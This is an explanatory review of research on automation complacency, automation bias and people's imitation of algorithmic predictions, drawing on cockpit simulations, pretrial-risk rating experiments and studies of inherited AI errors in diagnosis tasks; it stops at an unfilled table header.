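# Automation complacency and imitation of algorithms: what constant exposure to machine predictions does to human judgement

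## What are automation complacency, automation bias and imitation of a model?

A decision aid is a system that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Pilots, doctors, loan officers and judges all work with such systems. The final decision is left to a person partly because the person can catch the aid's errors and may have information about a case that the aid lacks. Aviation psychologists have long studied whether people keep catching errors and using their own knowledge once an aid has proved mostly right. They call a decline in checking *automation complacency* and the habit of going along with the aid *automation bias*. A newer question is whether constant exposure also leads to *imitation*, in which someone who sees a model's predictions for every case, day after day, begins to judge as the model does even before seeing its output for the next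 case.

Suppose a court clerk reads the files of people awaiting trial and estimates each person's chance of failing to appear if released. (Noti and Chen also had people rate defendants' risk in their experiment on imitation.) A statistical model shows its own estimate on the clerk's screen. For one man it shows 50%, though his file supports a much lower figure, because the data mistakenly include another man's convictions. If the clerk enters 50% without opening the file, that is a failure to check. If the clerk opens the file, notices that the convictions belong to someone else and still enters 50%, that is following the score against the evidence. Imitation can occur without a faulty score. After a year of seeing the model's estimates, the clerk reads a new file before any estimate appears and writes down 48%, where a year earlier the clerk would have written 30%.

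If the screen were switched off, the clerk would go back to opening the file and acting on the evidence, because the clerk still knows how to read a file. The 48% would remain, because imitation, unlike complacency and automation bias, changes the clerk's own judgement. Imitation is also the hardest of the three to notice, because a clerk who agrees with the score before seeing it appears to be giving an independent second opinion.

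### Terms, and a measure of how far advice moves people

An *initial judgement* is what the clerk decides about a case before seeing the model's output for it. An *unassisted judgement* is what the clerk decides when no output is available. The two can differ because a clerk who knows that an output is coming may put less work into the initial judgement. Imitation is a shift in either kind of judgement towards those the model has tended to give, and it may be harmless or even helpful if the model is good. Sometimes the clerk picks up a systematic error, such as overrating the risk of young defendants. If the clerk keeps making that error without the model, it is an *acquired bias*. *Deskilling* means that, after a period of assistance, a person performs worse unassisted than they would have without that period, whether or not their judgements have come to resemble the model's. *AI-induced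 deskilling in orthopedic surgery* raises this danger for surgeons.

The loss from imitation depends on the clerk's *unique human knowledge*, which is whatever the clerk knows about a case that the model does not, such as a remark by the defendant's employer in the corridor. The court can show the score for every defendant (*constant advice*) or only for those selected by a rule (*selective advice*). It may also provide *outcome feedback* by telling the clerk afterwards whether the defendant turned up. Without it, the clerk cannot learn from the job whether the model's estimates or the clerk's own earlier ones were more accurate.

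For the pull of a single piece of advice there is a simple measure, *advice influence*, the share of the distance from initial judgement to advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

advice influence = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the clerk starts at 30%, sees a score of 50% and settles on 40%, the influence is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 0.5. The influence is 0 if the clerk ignores the score and 1 if the clerk adopts it fully. If the clerk's initial judgement equals the score, the influence is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

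Advice influence measures how far people move from their first estimate, but imitation changes the first estimate itself. Suppose that a year later the same clerk starts at 48%, sees 50% and settles on 49%. The influence is again 0.5, although the final estimate for the same sort of defendant has risen from 40% to 49%. A researcher who recorded only advice influence could report no change even as the clerk's judgement converged with the model's.

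### Experiments in simulated cockpits and control rooms

The worry that people don't check automated systems enough came out of aviation. By 1976, the coding manual for NASA's aircraft incident reporting system had an entry for complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quote its description of a self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance through an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". They also remark that the term remained poorly defined. Investigators were applying it to crews who had already missed something, so the label is weak evidence that automation had made them less watchful.

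An early attempt to produce the effect in a laboratory mostly failed. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) sat 40 students at a mock radar screen for two hours and asked them to look for pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. A computer pointed out such pairs to half of the students but missed two real conflicts, one early in the session and one near the end. The aided students found 35 of the 40 conflicts that the computer missed (two for each of 20 students), and the unaided students found 36 of the same 40. The aided students were slower to find the first miss, taking 28 seconds on average against 14 for the others. For the second miss the times were 26 and 24 seconds, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. With only two misses per person, the experiment could have shown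 a large drop in detection but not a modest one.

Parasuraman and his co-workers had 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, work at a simplified flight simulation with three tasks on one monitor: keeping a target centred with a joystick, balancing the fuel in two tanks by switching pumps, and overseeing four meters for temperature and pressure. Software also monitored the meters. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer drifted away from its centre. Usually a red light came on and the software corrected the fault. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had to notice the drift and press a key.

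For half the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The prediction was that constant reliability would produce more complacency than varying reliability, even when the average was the same. It was based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of a premature cognitive commitment, a mindset that forms when someone first meets a device and hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. The design suits that prediction well because, over the first ten blocks, both groups had the same average number of software failures to find.

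The two groups' detection rates differed significantly in all twelve blocks except the first. After the fourth block, people whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures, while detection stayed low among those whose software had constant reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simple explanations. Both groups had detected faults equally well when they did everything by hand, and their reaction times did not differ. They were also equally good at tracking and fuel management, so the varying-reliability group had not caught more failures by neglecting the other tasks.

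Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose software missed seven faults in each block did not detect a significantly larger share than people whose software missed two. If that is right, an aid with constant reliability can make people complacent even when it performs poorly. But the study divided only two dozen people among four conditions, so it could have missed a fair-sized difference.

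For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the software off. The constant group then did better, though still not as well as the other group. This remaining gap is a kind of after-effect, but it is not imitation, because the software either dealt with a fault or did nothing, and so gave no estimates to copy.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal paper that followed, covers 40 people in two experiments and adds a condition in which monitoring the meters was the only task. When people also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel tanks, a gap in failure detection opened between constant and varying reliability after about 20 minutes. When they had only the meters to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This may be why the radar study found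 so little, since its students watched a single display with no competing manual control task.

People can also get worse at monitoring automation when they have no other task, if the job is too dull to hold their attention. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. More people caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten, both when they had only a simple task and when they did a complex task alongside others. People who had only a complex task did equally well early and late.

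### The account in terms of attention

Research on automation bias began separately, with studies of people acting on automated advice. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist. The literature distinguishes *commission errors*, in which someone acts on a wrong cue, from *omission errors*, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no cue. A pilot makes an omission error, for example, by letting the altitude drift because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter is in plain view.

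In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency occurs when a person has several tasks and the manual ones draw attention away from the automated one, so its failures go unseen. When the automation also gives advice, a person who has stopped checking the other instruments has little else to go on and makes errors of omission and commission. How strong these effects are depends on the person, the situation and the automation together. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

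The best evidence about attention comes from experiments that record what people looked at. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supply. The readings that could confirm or refute a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then showed for ten seconds, so the experimenters knew which readings each person had opened. In earlier studies with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. These people had generally not opened the readings they needed. Only a minority of those who had checked everything made the error.

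That minority is hard to explain by neglect alone. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues traced wrong compliance to three sources: incomplete checking, active discounting of readings that contradicted the aid, and a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people opened the right reading but failed to take it in. Inattention can explain the first and third. Discounting depends on how much weight people give to evidence they have understood, as when the clerk notices that the convictions belong to another man and enters 50% anyway.

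Two of the review's generalisations are also somewhat too broad. Practice may not cure complacency, but in the life-support studies people who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to accept a diagnosis without checking it, and in the 2012 experiments one failure changed behaviour more than a run of good performance did. Ordinary practice with a reliable aid contains few failures to learn from. Competing tasks make automation bias worse but are not necessary for it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people doing one task at a time, such as reading electrocardiograms or looking for cancer in scans.

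### The first failure after a good run

A decent aid rarely fails outside the laboratory, so the failure that matters most is often the first one a person meets. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied this first failure in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control plant, some with a decision aid and a control group without one. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning either disappeared or gave wrong advice. The first failure is a cleaner test because earlier comparisons of the two kinds of failure were confounded by differences in how much people expected an error.

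While it worked, the aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced people's workload. These benefits disappeared when it gave wrong advice or none, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues treat the damage from wrong advice as the sign of automation bias. Missing advice caused a longer delay and a smaller drop in accuracy. They attribute this to complacency, saying that people had lost track of the state of the plant and needed time to catch up. Nothing about a wrong score prompts the clerk to open the file, as a blank screen would.

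The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to automate less. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong advice about icing hurt pilots' performance more when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the problem. In the first life-support experiment of 2012, by contrast, complacency and automation bias appeared to the same extent whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also listed the repairs, or carried them out once the user approved. Only the most automated version caused problems when people had to return to manual control.

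### Weak and strong automation bias

Outside human-factors research, the term "automation bias" is now used more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses it for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Jovchevski and co-authors, philosophers and engineers at Delft, distinguish two kinds by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In *weak* automation bias, the person follows the cue without consulting accessible evidence against it. In *strong* automation bias, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the cue anyway. They count evidence as accessible if someone with the right training could recognise it as contradictory with reasonable effort, so a warning in a menu that nobody has time to open does not count.

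The division matches two older explanations. The first is that people save mental effort by using the aid as a shortcut, which gives the weak form. The second is that they trust the aid more than its performance warrants, which can give the strong form. It is hard to tell which explanation applies from how much trust people report, because their trust often doesn't match their behaviour. According to slides from the National Academies, the correlation between trusting automation and depending on it is positive but often low.

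Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak form with an experiment by Lyell and others in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with having no software, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. They illustrate the strong form with a study by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times, but in the other 38 cases, about 7% of all assisted estimates, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

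A reviewer of the philosophers' paper objected that this might not be a bias. The pathologists did not record how confident they were. An expert who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the AI do well before may reasonably defer to it, and some reasonable decisions to defer will turn out badly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is well calibrated depends on the system's actual performance, not on the user's confidence. They add the example of a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, but defers to the scoring system's high-risk label despite knowing that its data included few such people.

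The loan officer is a convincing case because the officer has a specific reason to distrust that particular score. Nobody has shown that the pathologists had one. The split of 38 bad changes to 29 good ones could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that deferring was a bad policy. An experiment by Klingbeil and others is closer to the loan officer's case. Players in a trust game first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice with an AI label encouraged them to. The same encouragement with a human expert's label had no significant effect. The AI label was enough to make many players act against a firm view they had already formed.

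Strong automation bias can occur only when a person's own judgement differs from the machine's. The pathologists could abandon a correct estimate for the AI's only because the two differed to begin with. If they had come to imitate the AI, they would have disagreed with it less often and reversed fewer estimates, and a hospital tracking reversals might have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

### When is low checking a fault?

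Some researchers would rather drop the word "complacency" because it implies blame. Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000, in a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault. They also make a fair point that complacency is hard to measure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition, in which a person monitors an automated system less often than some normative rate and misses failures as a result. Missed failures are easy to count but the normative rate is hard to establish, and many experiments have inferred complacency from the misses alone.

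Engineering models of monitoring suggest where such a rate would come from. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at a source of information to the degree that its expected value exceeds the effort of getting at it. If one in 200 of the clerk's scores in one court is badly wrong, and a ten-minute check always finds the error, checking every score takes about 33 hours for each error found. In a second court, where one score in ten is wrong, it takes 100 minutes. A clerk who skips most checks may be sensible in the first court and negligent in the second, but a single missed error wouldn't show which.

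People can also rely on an aid too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which people underestimated how reliable an imperfect aid was. Someone who checks every output of an excellent system has less time for cases where a check would help.

Participants in the flight simulation knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. But the experimenters had also told them to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, and the simulator corrected a missed fault by itself after ten seconds, so it is hard to say how often a sensible person should have looked at the meters. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to work this out for a task of this type by assigning a penalty to each way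 of dividing attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty for their monitoring than others did, as the complacency account would predict. Yet their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made it worse.

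This objection weakens the label "complacency" more than it weakens the 1992 comparison between the two groups. People whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures than those whose automation stayed constant, and did no worse at tracking or fuel management. The constant group could apparently have watched the meters more closely without measurably harming its other work. This is good evidence that automation of constant reliability makes people check less than they could, but it doesn't show how far their checking fell below the right rate.

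## Do people who always see an algorithm's predictions begin to copy them?

To detect imitation, an experiment has to compare the initial judgements of people who see a model's predictions with the judgements of people who never do. Noti and Chen (2023) made this comparison in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, using 1,096 online workers. Each worker read the profiles of 50 criminal defendants and rated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each would break the terms of release if freed before trial. The study mainly examined when an algorithm should offer advice, and its evidence of copying came from comparing different ways of offering it.

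### Five ways of giving advice

They took the model, the defendants and the constant-advice arrangement from an experiment that Green and Chen describe in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Green and Chen had built the model from US court records of 47,141 people released before trial. It uses five facts: age, type of offence, number of earlier arrests, number of earlier convictions, and whether the person has missed a court date before. It is a weak predictor, though typical of the tools that courts use. Given one defendant who went on to violate release and one who did not, it ranks the violator as riskier about two times in three. Green and Chen's participants read the same five facts plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost no knowledge beyond the model's to lose. Of the 300 defendants in the pool, 32.3% had missed court or been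 arrested again.

Noti and Chen compared five groups. One rated every defendant without advice. The other four gave an initial rating and could revise it if they were then shown the model's estimate. One group saw the estimate for all 50 defendants. Another saw it for a random selection of them. In a third, a learned rule showed the estimate when it was likely to help. In the last, a rule used the defendant's real outcome to determine whether the estimate would help. No court could use this last rule, because it requires knowing the future, but it gives an idea of how much well-timed advice could achieve.

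The learned rule depends on the person as well as the case. Noti and Chen trained it on past decisions to predict whether the model's estimate would improve a rating someone had just entered. Suppose the model's estimate for a man is 30%. A worker who has entered 70% may gain a lot from seeing it, while one who has entered 30% gains nothing. Cases are harder when the two numbers differ and the person tends to be right, and a rule based only on the model's confidence could miss them.

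Final ratings were significantly more accurate under the learned rule than under the fixed ways of advising, which ignored the person's answer. The same model produced the advice in each case, so the gain came from when people saw the advice. This task leaves little room for gains, though. Green and Chen scored each rating as 1 minus the squared distance between the rating and the outcome, counting a violation as 1 and no violation as 0. In their experiment, people without advice averaged 0.750, people with constant advice averaged 0.782 in their final ratings, and the model alone averaged 0.803.

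### Measuring the resemblance

To compare people's initial ratings with the model's, Noti and Chen used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The distributions here are the shares of all ratings that fall on 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. If *m* is the model's share at a given level and *h* is the people's share, the divergence from model to people is

D(model ‖ people) = Σ *m* × ln(*m* / *h*)

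with the sum running over the levels. It is zero when the two sets of shares match, and it grows when people seldom use ratings that the model gives often.

In an example with three rating levels, zero, low and high, the model puts none of its ratings at zero, 60% at low and 40% at high, or (0, 0.6, 0.4). The ratings of people who have never seen the model's are split (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The zero level adds nothing to the sum because the model never uses it. The other two levels add 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) and 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), for a total of about 0.15. If the ratings of people who always see the model's are split (0.02, 0.58, 0.40), the total is about 0.02.

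In the experiment, the divergence was 0.92 for people without advice and 0.32 for the initial ratings of people with constant advice. For the three groups that saw the estimate only some of the time, it was between 0.41 and 0.52. The ratings of people with constant advice therefore resembled the algorithm's most closely, but the groups with partial advice showed between two-thirds and 85% of the same drop in divergence.

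The direction of the measure matters because the model never gave a rating of zero. Measuring from people to model would require dividing by the model's share at zero, so the result would be infinite if even one person entered 0%. The measure is finite only from model to people, or after smoothing, which adds a tiny share to every level. From model to people, people's zeros count only because they leave fewer ratings for the other levels. If *z* is the share of people's ratings at zero, the zeros add exactly −ln(1 − *z*), which in the toy case is 0.105 of the first group's 0.154.

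If Noti and Chen's figures use natural logarithms and no smoothing, the drop in zero ratings explains only about 0.09 of the 0.60 fall. Zeros made up 10.5% of ratings without advice, which accounts for 0.11 of the 0.92, and 2.17% of initial ratings with constant advice, which accounts for 0.02 of the 0.32. The rest of the fall came from people redistributing their ratings among the levels that the model did use.

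Under the learned rule, 11.0% of initial ratings were zeros, which would add 0.12. Subtracting that from a figure between 0.41 and 0.52 leaves between 0.29 and 0.40. The same subtraction leaves 0.30 for the constant-advice group, who saw every estimate. Without the zeros, people under the learned rule may have come about as close to the model as the constant-advice group did, and the clearest difference between the two groups is in the zeros.

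### Why did people stop giving zeros?

People without advice rated about five of their 50 defendants at 0%, compared with about one in 50 for people who always saw the model's advice. People under the learned rule also saw many of the model's estimates, none of which was zero, but they rated defendants at 0% as often as people who had never seen the model.

Noti and Chen found that zero ratings were more accurate than the average rating, so losing them seems harmful. But never answering zero may be sensible caution, because under Green and Chen's scoring, 0% is a better answer than 10% only if the defendant's true chance of violating is below 5%, and about a third of the defendants in the pool did violate.

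Defendants who are very unlikely to violate are easy to score well on, so above-average accuracy on the 0% ratings doesn't settle whether those ratings reduced accuracy. Suppose one in ten of the defendants whom people rated at 0% went on to violate. The 0% ratings would average 0.90, far above the general average, but ratings of 10% for the same defendants would have averaged 0.91. Showing a loss would require comparing the 0% ratings with the constant-advice group's ratings of the same defendants.

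Some evidence suggests that people answer 0% too readily. One of Green and Chen's groups saw the model's prediction with each profile and learned the outcome after each rating. From the second rating on, this group answered 0% about 1.8 times as often as on the first, and 2.8 times as often in a parallel task about loan applicants. Each outcome was a yes or a no, and people seem to have begun answering in yes-or-no terms too. Their average score on the defendants was 0.751, against 0.774 for people who saw the same predictions without the outcomes. So a person who stops answering 0% after watching a cautious model may have lost either a good judgement or a bad habit.

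### Less influence but more resemblance

The group that always received advice gave the ratings closest to the model's before seeing its estimates, but changed its ratings least after seeing them. Its advice influence was 0.32 (the match with its divergence is a coincidence), compared with about 0.8 when advice appeared only some of the time.

The conflict is only apparent, because advice influence starts counting at the initial judgement. Let *s* be the share of the original gap that imitation has already closed by then, and *w* the advice influence. The final rating lies

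1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*)

of the way from the rating that the person would have given with no exposure to the model. If *s* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.32, that is 0.66. Someone who has not imitated at all and has an influence of 0.8 goes 0.8 of the way when advice appears and nowhere when it does not. If advice appears for one defendant in three, the average is about 0.27. The 0.5 and the one in three are only for illustration, as the experiment did not measure *s* for anyone. But they show how a group can seem to resist advice while its final ratings end up nearer to the model's.

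This arithmetic doesn't explain why the constant-advice group moved less. The coarse scale may be part of the reason. A person one step away from the model can only stay put or adopt its estimate, and many people may not bother to move a single step. A group that starts close to the model will have more of these cases. The remaining disagreements may also be the ones people feel most sure about. And the learned and all-knowing rules selected moments when the advice was likely to be an improvement, which may have made it easier to accept, so the random group is the fairer comparison.

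The 0.8 is the unusual figure. Logg and others, reviewing earlier experiments, reported in 2019 that people typically move 30 to 35% of the way towards advice, so the constant-advice group behaved quite normally. Higher figures occur, even among experts. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners' final estimates were closer to an algorithm's than to their own first estimates.

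The average influence also leaves out differences by defendants' race. When the model's estimate was above what people would otherwise have said, Green and Chen's participants raised their ratings more for Black defendants than for white ones, although the model did not use race. When the estimate appeared together with the profile, the influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. The gap fell to 0.07 when people had to enter their own rating first, so asking for an initial judgement seems to have made their use of the advice more even-handed, though not equal.

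### Does rarer advice carry more weight?

Noti and Chen found that people followed advice more when it was rarer. One explanation is that people treat an occasional estimate as a warning but stop noticing one that appears every time. Some theorists have assumed the opposite. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) contains a model of judges who respond more to an algorithm when they see it in a larger share of cases.

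A preregistered experiment has since tested the effect of withholding advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each person chose an option, then saw the AI's recommendation and could switch. For about half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the series and displayed "No advice available." The experiment measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions, when everyone received it.

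The effect of constant advice depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the top 30% for self-rated financial skill, acceptance was 53.3% after selective advice and 38.2% after constant advice. Among the rest, it was 68.1% after selective advice and 73.4% after constant advice, a difference small enough to be chance. The pattern did not depend on whether people had actually chosen well.

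Selective advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the AI's advice. On decisions they had first got wrong, experts in the two groups initially accepted advice at similar rates, 60.6% and 56.7%. Later the rate was 67.2% with selective advice and 41.4% with constant advice. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that selective advice raised the experts' confidence in the AI, so the results don't fit the idea that scarcity makes advice seem more valuable. The researchers think that repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view is tiring, and the experts did report less mental burden when advice was selective. But the researchers estimate that the reduced burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of a difference of about 15, leaving most of it unexplained.

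The finance experiment helps with one puzzle in the earlier one, because on the last two decisions the AI always recommended something other than what the person had chosen. People with constant advice therefore could not have been less receptive merely because they already agreed with it. At least for people who think themselves expert, constant exposure can directly make them less receptive to advice. But this is a poor explanation of Noti and Chen's 0.8, because people in the finance experiment who did not feel expert showed no scarcity effect. Noti and Chen's participants were online workers rating criminal defendants, and few of them probably felt expert at it.

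### Is this copying?

Two sets of ratings can have the same distribution without agreeing on a single case. Suppose the model rates one defendant at 20% and another at 60%, and the clerk rates the first at 60% and the second at 20%. The divergence between the two distributions is zero, even though the clerk and the model disagree about both defendants. To show that someone has adopted the model's judgement, the gap between their rating and the model's rating of the same defendant would need to shrink. A low divergence is a weaker finding, because it shows only that people's ratings are distributed across the scale in the same way as the model's.

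Learning to use the scale could account for a large part of the effect. Green and Chen found that initial ratings in their constant-advice group were more accurate than ratings by people with no advice, although both groups could see only the profile when making them. The scores were 0.772 and 0.750 for defendants, and 0.799 and 0.757 for loan applicants. Green and Chen concluded that seeing the algorithm's predictions had trained people to make better predictions themselves. Initial ratings of defendants improved over the 40 cases each person rated, while those of loan applicants improved sharply after the first case.

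People can hardly learn from one example how to weigh a credit score against an interest rate, but they can learn that the model's answers are moderate. Under this scoring, a person who entered 30% for every defendant would average 0.781, and one who entered 30% for every loan would average about 0.806. Both scores are better than those of the improved initial ratings. So people could have made the whole gain by learning to avoid extreme answers, without getting any better at judging which defendants were riskier. Avoiding extremes would also reduce their divergence from a model that rates mostly near the middle of the scale, as weak predictors usually do.

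People who always see the algorithm's estimate could also give middling initial ratings because they make little effort, entering a rough 30% and waiting for the estimate. People who see estimates for only some defendants have more reason to take care, because their initial rating may be final. Constant advice would then seem to teach people the most even if nobody had learned anything. Green and Chen's accuracy figures cannot rule this out, because guessing 30% without much thought scores so well.

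Beginning to copy is a change within a person, but Noti and Chen inferred it from differences between groups. With 1,096 people in five groups, chance differences in rating habits are unlikely to explain the fall from 0.92 to 0.32. Still, the comparison cannot distinguish a slow drift over 50 defendants from an adjustment after the first two or three, and it cannot show whether people would keep any errors they had picked up once the model was gone. The groups also read different wording, so some of the difference could be due to what people had heard about the advice before they saw any.

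The participants also had little reason to resist the model's estimates. They were lay people who received no outcome feedback, so the estimates were their only clue to what a reasonable rating looked like. We can't tell from this experiment whether an experienced bail judge would shift less, because she has other clues, or shift just as much and lose more by it, because she has more knowledge of her own to give up.

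Even allowing for these objections, exposure to a model's estimates changed the ratings that people gave before they saw the next estimate, and constant exposure nearly eliminated one answer that the model never gave. People were imitating the model's general pattern of answers, but it remains unproven that they also copied its estimates for particular defendants.

### A drift towards dengue

Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) followed people's initial judgements over time in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a study of medical diagnosis. They asked 46 lay people in the UK to decide from ten symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person diagnosed 60 patients with one model and 60 with another, in random order, answering both before and after seeing the model's diagnosis. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. About 90%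 of the other's training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. The researchers chose the patients so that each model diagnosed 30 correctly and 30 incorrectly.

Although participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, their initial diagnoses of dengue became more common as they worked with the skewed model. These diagnoses became less common with the balanced model, where the odds that a participant first answered dengue rather than a cold were multiplied by 0.90 for each unit of time in the analysis. With the skewed model, the multiplier was 1.23 times as large, or about 1.11. Roughly half of the difference between the models therefore comes from the decline in dengue diagnoses with the balanced model, and the rise with the skewed model is modest.

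People seldom accepted the skewed model's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the lopsided errors and stopped relying on the model. Yet their first answers still moved toward those of the model they apparently distrusted. In Noti and Chen's constant-advice group, too, the advice had little influence, but people's answers grew more like the model's.

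The evidence is weaker than the contrast's p-value of 0.003 suggests. The researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plans, and they label it exploratory. Their statistical model has no term for differences between people, so it treats thousands of answers from 46 participants as independent, which tends to make p-values too small. No group worked without a predictive model. The drift may also have been a reasonable inference, because frequent dengue diagnoses from the tool give people with no other information some reason to think that many of these patients have it.

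### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Noti and Chen's imitation result, and the work that builds on it is mostly theoretical. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that chooses which facts a person may consider, such as which tests a doctor should run. The algorithm can pick facts the person already uses well, which gives better predictions now, or more informative facts whose importance the person has yet to learn. The more the algorithm's designer values future predictions, the more often the algorithm should choose the more informative facts.

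*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) extends this approach and cites Noti and Chen's experiment as evidence that people learn from repeated contact with AI. In its model, a person's error about how much a fact matters shrinks towards zero the more often they see that fact together with the true outcome. Noti and Chen's participants never saw an outcome, so they could learn only from the algorithm's estimates, and nothing in that process would correct them if the estimates were wrong.

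In a field trial with a real judge, Imai and others found no evidence that seeing an algorithm's output in some cases affected the judge's decisions in others. However, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that Imai and his co-authors acknowledged the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

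## Do people keep a model's errors after it is taken away?

Noti and Chen never took the model away from people who had been seeing its estimates, so they could not test whether those people had acquired a bias from it. That test requires a model with a known error, people who would rarely make that error on their own, and a later period of work without the model.

### A model that was wrong about one kind of sample

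Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark or, for half of the participants, if most were light. The majority colour made up 80%, 70% or 60% of the cells. Everyone practised first, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed the practice twice.

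Some participants then worked with a simulated AI that displayed "positive" or "negative" above each sample. In the first two experiments it labelled 60 samples, 50 of them correctly. The other ten were all the samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light, which it labelled as if most cells were dark. The researchers kept these samples out of the opening trials, so the AI's first labels were all correct.

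The task was easy to do alone. People without the model misclassified 5 to 7% of the 40/60 samples and no more than 4% of any other kind. Vicente and Matute's participants knew the rule and could see the cells, so anyone who adopted the model's answer on a 40/60 sample could easily have classified it correctly themselves. In the dengue study by von Felten and others, by contrast, drifting towards the tool's diagnoses may have been reasonable.

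The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed the model while they had it. The 85 students with the model misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for the 84 who worked alone.

The second experiment added a period without the model. Of 199 online participants, 100 classified 60 samples with the model and then 25 more without it, while the other 99 worked alone throughout. While the model was available, the group using it got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% for the group working alone. After it was taken away, the error rates were 18% for the group that had used it and 5% for the other group.

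In the third experiment, 98 people classified 40 samples with the model and then 40 alone, and 99 people did the reverse. Those who began with the model misclassified 37% of the 40/60 samples while they had it and 33% afterwards. Those who began alone misclassified 7%, and then 37% once they had the model. Vicente and Matute had expected working alone first to protect people from the model's error, but it did not.

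The third experiment had no group that worked alone throughout, so the 33% can't be compared with results from unassisted people at the same stage of the session. But tiredness is a poor explanation for it, because people in the second experiment who classified 85 samples alone did no worse at the end than at the start.

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the second experiment with 86 medical students, half of whom had the model, and found similar results. The disease was invented, so the students' medical knowledge didn't help. The study shows that medical students can adopt a model's error on a colour-comparison task, but not that they would do so in real diagnosis.

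| Errors on 40/60 samples | With the model | After the model had gone | People who had not had the model |
|---|---|---|---|
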